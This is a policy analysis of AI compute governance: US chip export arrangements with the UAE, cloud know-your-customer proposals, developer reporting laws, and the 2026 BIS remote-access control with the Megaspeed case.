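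The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that 35,000 of these chips would take up about 100 megawatts of data-center capacity. That is roughly 2.9 kilowatts per chip, twice the figure in the H100 example.

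Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips* reports that G42's chips would operate under a compliance framework that G42 developed and the Commerce Department approved. G42 would apply the safeguards from day to day, while Commerce could review its reports and withhold later licenses. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. One officer can verify a delivery, but continuously monitoring who rents the chips would require regular access to the operator's records.

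On July 10, 2026, the United States dropped the license requirement for much of this trade. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
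- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies still need a license or a place on the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally take part in license reviews, have no stated role in these decisions. Commerce also plans to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati AI investor.

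G42 and Core42's status expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that they will have to apply to keep the status if they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, but it didn't define the term. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Leber and colleagues think this would give Washington more oversight of the company. But American ownership alone would not give BIS much information, because American companies don't have to tell it who uses their chips in the United States.

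BIS justifies the easing by citing the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and export controls. It expects about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would give it fewer chances to question buyers and attach conditions.

Leber and colleagues find it unclear what the United States got in return. They see no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. When the talks began, two of them proposed judging the deals by whether Washington used its considerable leverage to reduce the risks (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*). The group's later analysis suggests that Washington gave much of that leverage away.

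One of their objections has weakened somewhat since August. They warned that the easing removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers, because those limits were conditions of export licenses. But the July rule kept restrictions based on how a buyer uses the chips, and the November rule added one for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. That restriction applies worldwide, so G42's place on the list doesn't exempt the company. The other security and reporting conditions in the old licenses haven't been replaced in this way.

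The practical effect may also take years to appear. A million Blackwell chips, at 2.9 kilowatts each, would need 2.9 gigawatts, more than twice the total power of any site in Epoch AI's tracker. Leber and colleagues expect the war in the region to slow investment, and think G42 has less talent and capacity than the American cloud companies.

### Competition for the next site

A government that adds conditions risks losing the project. To start powering its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis, Tennessee, xAI put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval," according to Epoch AI researchers quoted by TechSpot. xAI could therefore choose its environmental regulator without moving the data center.

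Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, partly because of their electricity use, and developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state next door. Johor now has a 473-megawatt site that Epoch AI ranks among the world's five largest by power. The pause clearly helped Johor, though cheap land and electricity would have attracted some of that investment anyway.

Governments often compete for data centers by offering tax breaks. More than 30 American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, usually in return for a minimum investment or number of jobs. A state could also require the developer to report its AI chips and main tenants as a condition of the exemption. Reporting would cost little compared with the tax on billions of dollars' worth of servers, so the developer might accept it. A limit on which models it could train would be far more likely to make it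 build elsewhere.

Competition also affects national rules. Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the treatment the UAE received. If Washington agrees, it will have fewer licenses to attach conditions to. A federal reporting rule for all large sites would avoid competition between American states, though companies could still compare the United States with other countries.

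### Authority over a finished site

Local governments lose most of their bargaining power once construction is under way, because a developer with a valid permit can usually finish and use the building even if the council later changes its mind. Regulators keep some authority after that. Air permits limit how long generators may run, and many need renewal. New buildings or turbines normally require another application. Replacing old chips with new ones may not require one if the site stays within its existing power supply, so the site's computing power can more than double without planning officials knowing.

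Federal lease conditions can last as long as the lease. Abroad, Washington can still withhold future chips.

The electricity supply gives governments a more immediate form of control. The Texas law requires large sites that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when the grid is short of power. The same equipment could stop a training run, unless the site could generate enough of its own power. Disconnecting the site would also cut off every other customer in the building. The law authorizes disconnection for grid emergencies, so a regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous model would need separate legal authority, and would first have to know which site was training it.

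## Cloud provision: identifying who rents the computing power

A cloud provider can cut off one customer's account without affecting the others, whereas switching off a data center's electricity stops every customer in the building. The provider also already keeps records on each account holder. These records are good evidence of how much computing power a customer has rented, weaker evidence of who the customer really is, and weaker still of what the customer is doing with it.

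### What a provider's records contain

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and interviews with six companies to work out what cloud providers can see.

| Record | Examples | What it helps establish | How a customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, billing address, payment card, network addresses, login times | Identity | Use false documents or a front company |
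| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Amount of computing | Very difficult |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between servers | Amount and purpose | Run the work less efficiently |
| Chip data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Amount and purpose | Run the work less efficiently |
| Code and data | Model design, training data | Purpose | No need, because the provider normally can't see them |

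Billing data put a ceiling on a customer's computation:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak speed × time.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days. The chips could perform at most 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the rate assumed earlier for training, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵. The provider can therefore be fairly sure, without looking at any code, that the customer did not complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those machines that month. It can't rule out a run of 10²⁵, the EU's threshold.

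Purpose is harder to establish because the same 20,000 chips could train one large model, train many small ones or answer users' questions. Training a large model tends to keep all the chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Programs that classify workloads have reached 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs and only ten were reportable training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms.

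A customer can also disguise a training run, for example by leaving chips partly idle, but it then pays for the wasted time. On a run costing tens of millions of dollars, this might deter a business, but it would matter less to a government-funded group. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they are running, then check the declarations automatically and have staff investigate doubtful cases.

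Contracts limit how far those investigations can go. Providers normally promise not to examine a customer's code or data unless they must to keep the service running or comply with the law. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and manage all the software themselves. The provider then gets less information from inside the machines, though it still controls the network and can measure power use.

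Confidential computing is a stronger barrier because it keeps even the provider from seeing the customer's work. The same technology could eventually let a customer prove one fact about a model, such as which tests the developer had run on it, without revealing anything else. Companies have not yet shown that this works in commercial use.

Resellers can hide the user altogether. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a reseller knows the reseller's name and total usage, but it may not know whether one developer is using all 5,000 or 50 businesses are using 100 each.

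### Proposals to check the largest customers

In 2023 cloud providers had no legal duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require checks on customers using very large amounts of computing power. They suggested starting at roughly the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models at the time. The scheme would work like this:

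1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
2. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider establishes its legal identity, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It checks the answers against government registers.
3. The customer explains in general terms what the computing power is for. The provider watches for usage that doesn't fit, such as signs of training by a customer that claimed to be running a finished model.
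4. The provider reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.
5. If a customer reaches the threshold without passing the checks, the provider ends its access.

The threshold would keep the number of checks small. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually involve a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a leading developer or about as much.

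The threshold has quickly become dated. GPT-4's training is commonly estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which 20,000 H100s can perform in a month. A rule fixed at that level would now cover many more companies than it would have in 2023. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews, but reviewers would have reason to raise the threshold to keep the number of checks manageable and reason to lower it as algorithms improve.

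The following year, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also protect models from theft, keep records for investigators, verify what developers told the government and enforce its decisions. For example, a provider could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Providers would keep most records themselves and report only very large runs or suspected violations. The scheme would cover American developers as well as foreign ones, so it was designed for oversight.

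Providers can already suspend accounts, so enforcement would need little new technology, but it would need new law because no American statute specifies when a provider must stop a training run. Providers can't yet block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data, so they would have to act against the whole account.

California came close to enacting such duties in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. When a customer rented enough capacity to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to:

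- record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records of access to the cluster and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

These duties would have applied whatever the customer's nationality, but only for clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ training operations, the bill's main threshold for a model, in about five months, but its operator would have had no duty to check who was renting it. Newsom's veto message criticized the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, not for its customer checks.

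### The rule proposed in January 2024

The federal government proposed a broader but less thorough check. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would cover "infrastructure as a service," meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The term includes free trials and small web servers as well as AI clusters. The proposal's main purpose was to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services anonymously.

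Each US provider, including American resellers, would write a customer identification program. The provider would collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and network addresses. It would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is someone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Every year it would certify the program to Commerce and disclose how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

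A Texas shell company with an American owner would escape verification. A customer of an American provider's foreign subsidiary might also escape it, because the proposal did not treat such subsidiaries as US providers. The proposal would still cover a subsidiary that counted as a reseller of its parent's service.

A US provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent identification program. If Commerce asked for a copy of that program, the provider would have 10 days to supply it. If evidence emerged that the reseller was not following the program, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

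Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's analysis, points out that this duty could begin before any training took place, because it would cover any transaction that "results or could result in" such training. A provider would have to report if it knew of the transaction or was aware of a high probability of it, and deliberately avoiding the facts would be no defense. An order for 20,000 networked H100s might trigger a report, even if the customer had not explained its plans.

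The report would disclose the customer's contact and payment details and the existence of a training run. It would not have to describe the model's abilities or the developer's safety tests. Commerce left the technical definition of a reportable model for later.

The proposal's two "special measures" would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict cloud accounts. One would apply to a foreign country where many people used or resold American cloud services for cyberattacks, and the other to a foreign person with a pattern of doing so. Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. Neither measure would let the government stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model that nobody had yet misused, and neither would apply to Americans.

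The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many of some 1,800 telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services. It assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts subject to the rule each year, and that checking each account would take about 20 minutes. The largest providers probably open far more accounts than that.

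### One of its two legal bases is gone

The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, covers customer identification, record keeping and special measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, added the reports on AI training and the requirement that foreign resellers verify their customers.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Commerce could still use the 2021 order to require customer identification and impose special measures. That order also mentions people who sublet cloud services, so it might support some checks on resellers. The AI training reports would probably need a new order. A president could issue one quickly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which both earlier orders drew on and which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring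 a national emergency. That law would be a poor basis for routine checks on American developers.

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized it since.

### How customer checks worked at banks

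The Bank Secrecy Act has required American banks to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Regulators did little to enforce the requirement for more than a decade, and Egan and Heim describe compliance in those years as low. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and other banks' reporting rose sharply. Congress later added customer identification, checks on beneficial owners and closer scrutiny of risky customers. In 2022 it increased the rewards for whistleblowers.

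Banks can also lose far more than they did in 1985. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges over failing to monitor for money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. This suggests that regulators are willing to impose large penalties, but also that a major bank could neglect its duties for years.

Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, more than 200 times Commerce's highest estimate of the cloud rule's cost. Banks have to monitor millions of customers, whereas a check limited to the largest AI developers would cover perhaps a few dozen.

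The evidence that bank checks reduce crime is weaker than the evidence that fines make banks do the paperwork. In 2011, after decades of identification rules, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Seizures are an incomplete measure, because the checks may also deter some criminals and help investigators after a crime.

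Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, and some customers avoided the reports by splitting larger sums into smaller deposits. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Shell companies created another problem, and from January 2024 a new rule required most American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. Egan and Heim expected that information to help cloud providers identify who was behind front companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which made the information much less useful for domestic checks.

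Very few customers can pay for a leading training run, so a cloud provider could investigate each of them more thoroughly than a bank can investigate its customers, even commissioning reports on who owns them. But the provider would find it harder to detect the activity itself, because it has to infer a training run from indirect signs, while a bank can see the payment it is looking for.

### Developers that own their data centers

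Google, Meta and xAI train models in data centers they own, so no outside provider can report them. Customer checks would therefore miss some of the largest developers while covering smaller ones that rent.

Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating a company that supplies its own computing power as a provider, so it could not avoid the rules by calling the work internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, with an interest in leaving out anything that might delay a model. They see a similar problem where a provider has invested heavily in its customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. They suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protection and possibly licenses for providers.

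Biden's revoked order had addressed part of the gap directly. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from American industry, to require developers to report their largest training runs. Owners also had to report the locations of clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. These requirements applied to Google as well as to companies that rented computing power, but the order did not provide a way to check the reports.

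Several newer laws put duties on the developer, regardless of who owns the chips.

| Law | Main developers covered | What they must report to a government | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ training operations | That a model has reached the threshold or will do so, within two weeks; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
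| California's SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of the risks from using models internally | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

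All three laws also require developers to have procedures for managing severe risks. A regulator can therefore learn what no cloud provider knows, such as which dangers the developer tested for and what went wrong. The EU's two-week notice is the closest of these duties to a training-run report, though it applies only to models that developers put on the EU market. California's summaries can cover models used internally and never released. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duties for cluster operators, and neither of the other two laws makes cloud providers check their customers.

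Direct duties rely on the developer to decide whether it has crossed the threshold and whether an event counts as an incident, so the regulator needs another source if the developer stays silent. SB 53 protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and a released model may be capable enough to raise suspicion. For a developer that rents computing power, billing records would be better evidence than either, because they show whether it had enough chip-hours to cross the threshold. For a developer that owns its data centers, a regulator would have to work from chip deliveries and electricity use, or send inspectors.

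Customer checks and developer duties therefore work better together. The developer explains what it is training and how it manages the risks, and regulators can use the provider's records to check whether that explanation is plausible. A government that could impose only one of the two would probably learn more from developer duties, since a list of renters leaves out companies such as Google that train models on their own hardware.

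### Splitting work between providers

A customer could divide a training run among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. It could also start training with one provider, then copy the unfinished model to another and continue. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of leading models has tended to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold were slightly above the largest existing run, a developer of the next generation would have to split its run among around ten providers with enough spare chips. That would be difficult to arrange secretly and would slow the training.

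This reply works less well for developers that are catching up. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ could stay below it at each provider by splitting the run between two. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers monitor how fast a customer is computing as well as its running total. A customer that rents 50,000 H100s for three weeks may stay below the threshold, but few businesses need that many chips for anything except a very large model.

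Providers could also compare customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the others. American competition law may restrict this, though the authorities have said that companies can properly share information about cyber threats. Matching lists would identify a developer that used its own name with every provider, but could miss one that used a different front company for each.

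### Privacy and the cost to American providers

Privacy objections are strongest against the 2024 proposal, because it would collect data from every cloud customer to find a small number of hackers and AI developers. Collecting data only from customers above a high computing threshold would avoid most of the privacy problem. Nearly all of those customers would be companies, which European privacy law protects less than individuals, and the provider could measure their usage without opening their files.

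Even with a high threshold, foreign customers would still distrust the US government. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States for failing to adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report customers in allied countries to those countries' governments, which would then share some information with Washington. This would ease the legal conflict but make the system slower and dependent on each ally's cooperation.

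Customers who dislike the checks could move to providers in other countries. Some companies raised this concern when Commerce first asked for comments in 2021. The risk is serious for ordinary web hosting, which has many alternative providers. It is smaller for customers that need tens of thousands of advanced chips, because few providers outside the large American companies can supply them, but this risk will grow if other countries build more capacity without adopting similar rules.

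### Ball's case against compute governance at home

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects compute governance as a way to oversee American developers. Governments have mostly used it to deny adversaries computing power, and Ball argues that doing the same to the domestic economy would make no sense. Ball considers monitoring computations on the chips themselves even worse, because it would create a security weakness in all advanced AI hardware and possibly a means of government surveillance. It could also push AI work into an underground market.

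Ball proposes that the government authorize competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers could opt in, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would examine a company's overall practices, because thresholds based on the size of a training run can miss important models. Ball notes, for example, that many existing thresholds would not have covered early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run.

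Ball's chapter on compute governance does not discuss customer checks, and the objections to denial and on-chip monitoring mostly do not apply to them. A provider can identify a customer and count its chip-hours without refusing service, changing the hardware or reading any code. The point about thresholds is more serious, because a know-your-customer scheme needs some way to decide which customers to check. Basing the threshold on total rented computing power would help, since that total would include the additional training as well as the main run.

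Ball also observes that only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the law can find them fairly easily. If regulators already know these companies, a customer check will add few names. It would be more useful for spotting a newcomer before it released anything and for testing what the known companies said about their training. The same records would also help Ball's own scheme. That scheme is voluntary, so the certifiers would have no access to a developer that declined to join, but the cloud provider would still know how much computing power the developer was renting.

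## Cloud provision: licensing remote access from abroad

Since November 2026, the United States has required a license for AI chips that go into certain foreign data centers if the chips will be rented to customers linked to Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS enforces this requirement through the hardware rather than the rental contract. The United States has not required cloud providers to identify their customers.

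BIS used to treat renting a chip very differently from buying one. In January 2009 it concluded that the EAR did not cover computing power supplied through grid or cloud computing, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that no export took place when a foreign customer ran a program on an American server but couldn't download it. The interim final rule narrows this position considerably but does not overturn it.

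A Chinese company could therefore rent H100s in Malaysia that its own subsidiary there could not buy without a license.

| Arrangement | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company | No license for the rental | License for the chips above a threshold |
| The Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | License | License |
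| The Malaysian operator sends the chips to China | License | License |
| An American operator rents chips in Texas to the Chinese company | No license for the rental | No license under the new rule |

The last arrangement falls outside the rule because the rule applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. Selling servers to a data center in Texas is none of these, even if the data center's main customer is in Beijing.

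### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total. BIS did not quantify the remote use that it wanted to stop, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Some of the best evidence comes from lenders. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes $48 billion of data-center lending in Southeast Asia and identifies three borrowers with large Chinese customers:

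- Bridge Data Centres, a Bain Capital company, was seeking $6.6 billion, partly for Malaysian sites whose customers include ByteDance.
- Digital Halo was seeking $372 million and has a Malaysian site that serves Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company.
- GMI Cloud wanted $300 million to buy Nvidia chips for a Thai data center that it expected to serve Tencent, the owner of WeChat.

GMI Cloud's loan would buy about 5,900 chips at $51,000 each, the price implied by the servers that Malaysian customs seized in October. The other two loans are harder to convert into a number of chips, because the money also pays for buildings and for capacity that other customers use. But the three projects show that China's biggest technology companies rent computing power abroad on a large scale, through companies they don't own.

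### Megaspeed: rental and alleged diversion

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the best-documented case. It involves both a rental agreement that may have been lawful and an allegation that hardware went to users who weren't allowed to have it.

*US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Singapore corporate records, obtained by Bloomberg, that show the rental side. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. That June it paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit on rented computing power. Such deposits are normal for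 "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, because they often wait for a guaranteed customer before buying any.

Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The arrangement may well have been legal at the time if the chips stayed there and Megaspeed had no Chinese parent. If it did have one, its suppliers would have needed a license from November 2023 onward, wherever the chips were.

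Press reports put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, and some of the chips may have been diverted to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. At $51,000 each, $12 billion would buy about 235,000 chips, though the reports don't establish how many Megaspeed received or sent on. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No charges against it or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

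A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That same month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

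Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026), 17 months after the inspection. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on the company (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed may have mattered more in the meantime, although Megaspeed could keep renting out the chips it already had.

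Commerce listed seven companies in all, including Speedmatrix and Apex. It cited a significant risk that they were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. That standard doesn't require proof of diversion, and Stanciuc reports that Commerce's specific findings about Apex are unclear. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the listing.

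### What section 744.24 requires

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, concerns data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into such a data center. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the chips' combined total processing performance). The control does not cover HBM sold separately.

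"Knowledge" is about as broad here as in the 2024 cloud proposal. Awareness of a high probability is enough, and a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who will rent the servers. But a supplier that makes proper inquiries and is told convincing lies may not have the required knowledge.

Several provisions make the control harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
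- **Indirect access.** The Bureau of Industry and Security included computing power that a data center supplies indirectly, so putting a reseller between the operator and a Chinese customer doesn't remove the license requirement.
- **Changes of use.** An operator that bought chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a license at that point. This applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand.
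- **Foreign-made servers.** Some foreign products normally escape US export rules if their American content is small enough. This control ignores that allowance, so a covered American chip stays covered inside a server built in Taiwan.

BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It also expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that a data center's customer relationships may now matter as much for compliance as the hardware's destination.

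The control also appears to cover American cloud companies' foreign data centers. The exemption for companies with US headquarters applies only to the separate five-country license requirement, so an American provider would still need a license if it planned to rent a large part of its Johor site to ByteDance.

"Commercial recommender systems," such as the software that chooses what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it will be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, uses AI chips both to recommend videos and to develop language models. An operator that can't see a customer's code would largely have to accept the customer's description of it, and the customer could change what it runs after the operator has checked.

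Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions." BIS probably relies on this indirect threat because its authority is limited. The EAR treat a change in a chip's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can require a license. An operator that continues an old rental changes neither, so it makes no transfer for BIS to license.

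### From 12 million TPP to a training run

The threshold is low compared with a leading developer's needs. At a TPP of 15,832 per H100, it equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Each performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second at best. At 40% of that speed, 758 of them perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, this comes to

3 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

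That is less than a quarter of 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The same chips would need almost 13 months to reach it.

A customer just under the threshold could still train a capable model. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training V3, the Chinese developer's leading model at the end of 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. About 750 H100s could perform that many in a little over four months, and better algorithms would reduce the time needed to train an equally capable model.

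With Nvidia's more recent B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is only

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips.

The amount of computation is about the same, since the rule counts performance instead of chips, but the equipment takes up less space. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would exceed the threshold, and 333 chips need less than a megawatt, including cooling and other overheads. A customer that crossed the threshold at a 100-megawatt site could be using less than 1% of the site's power, so permits and satellite images wouldn't help BIS find that customer.

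The threshold applies to the capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A company that rents 750 H100s for a year gets about 9 × 10²⁴ operations without crossing it, while one that rents 5,000 for a day crosses it easily but gets only about 1.7 × 10²³. Adding up chip-hours, as researchers have proposed for customer checks, would rank the first company higher.

### Several small orders

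A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. No single rental would reach the threshold, and the operators would not necessarily know about each other's rentals. Together the 7,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, twice the EU's threshold.

A developer would struggle to use chips in different countries for a single training run, because they exchange data much more slowly than chips in the same building. It could much more easily use them to run separate experiments, train several smaller models or answer customers' questions. The limit therefore works best against large clusters, which are also the most useful for training leading models.

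The definition of linked data centers may not prevent this kind of splitting. It fits one operator that runs several sites as a single system, but it is less clear whether unrelated sites become "linked" when a customer connects them with its own software. An operator would have trouble complying with a rule that depended on what its customer rented elsewhere.

The threshold also needs clarification for sites with several Chinese customers. In describing the control, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" and in others for "companies." Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same data center. Together they rent 1,000 chips, which is above the limit, but each company is far below it. Counting them together would catch front companies that divide an order among themselves, but it would also require licenses for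 operators with many small Chinese customers.

Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how computing power is added up to be important subjects for public comments. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some may do this simply to comply, but others could divide their sites into unconnected units that each stay just below 12,000,000 TPP.

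### Reaching a foreign operator through its chips

A Malaysian company renting servers in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may have no office, staff or bank account in the United States, but US regulators can still reach it. The chips remain subject to the EAR after delivery, so a prohibited change of use can break US law even though nothing crosses a border. Regulators also have leverage because the operator will probably want more chips, spare parts and software updates.

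The second threat is likely to be more persuasive, because US prosecutors may never get hold of the company's directors, but BIS can put the company on the Entity List. Listing matters a great deal to a growing cloud company that has promised customers the next generation of Nvidia chips, and less to one that has enough chips for the next three or four years or can replace Nvidia's with Huawei's.

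Lenders have made the threat more immediate. The News International reports that banks now want to inspect borrowers' customer lists and see US export licenses before releasing money for chips. They worry that a data center won't repay its loan if it can't get chips or keep its Chinese customers. Citi and JPMorgan Chase are among the banks seeking stricter terms for Bridge's loan, which has delayed the sale of parts of it to other lenders. At least one bank declined to fully underwrite Digital Halo's loan, and a private credit fund stepped back from GMI Cloud's.

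This happened within about two weeks of the rule taking effect, before BIS was known to have refused any license under it. A bank can ask for contracts that a foreign operator might not show to BIS, and it has its own money at stake. But banks need only enough information to protect their loans, and an operator that pays cash doesn't have to satisfy them.

### What BIS would learn from an application

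To decide whether a remote-access license is justified, BIS would need more than the usual details of a shipment. It would have to know at least:

- who operates the data center and who owns the operator;
- which Chinese companies will use the chips, including through resellers;
- how much computing power they will get and for how long;
- whether they plan to train models, run them or do something else.

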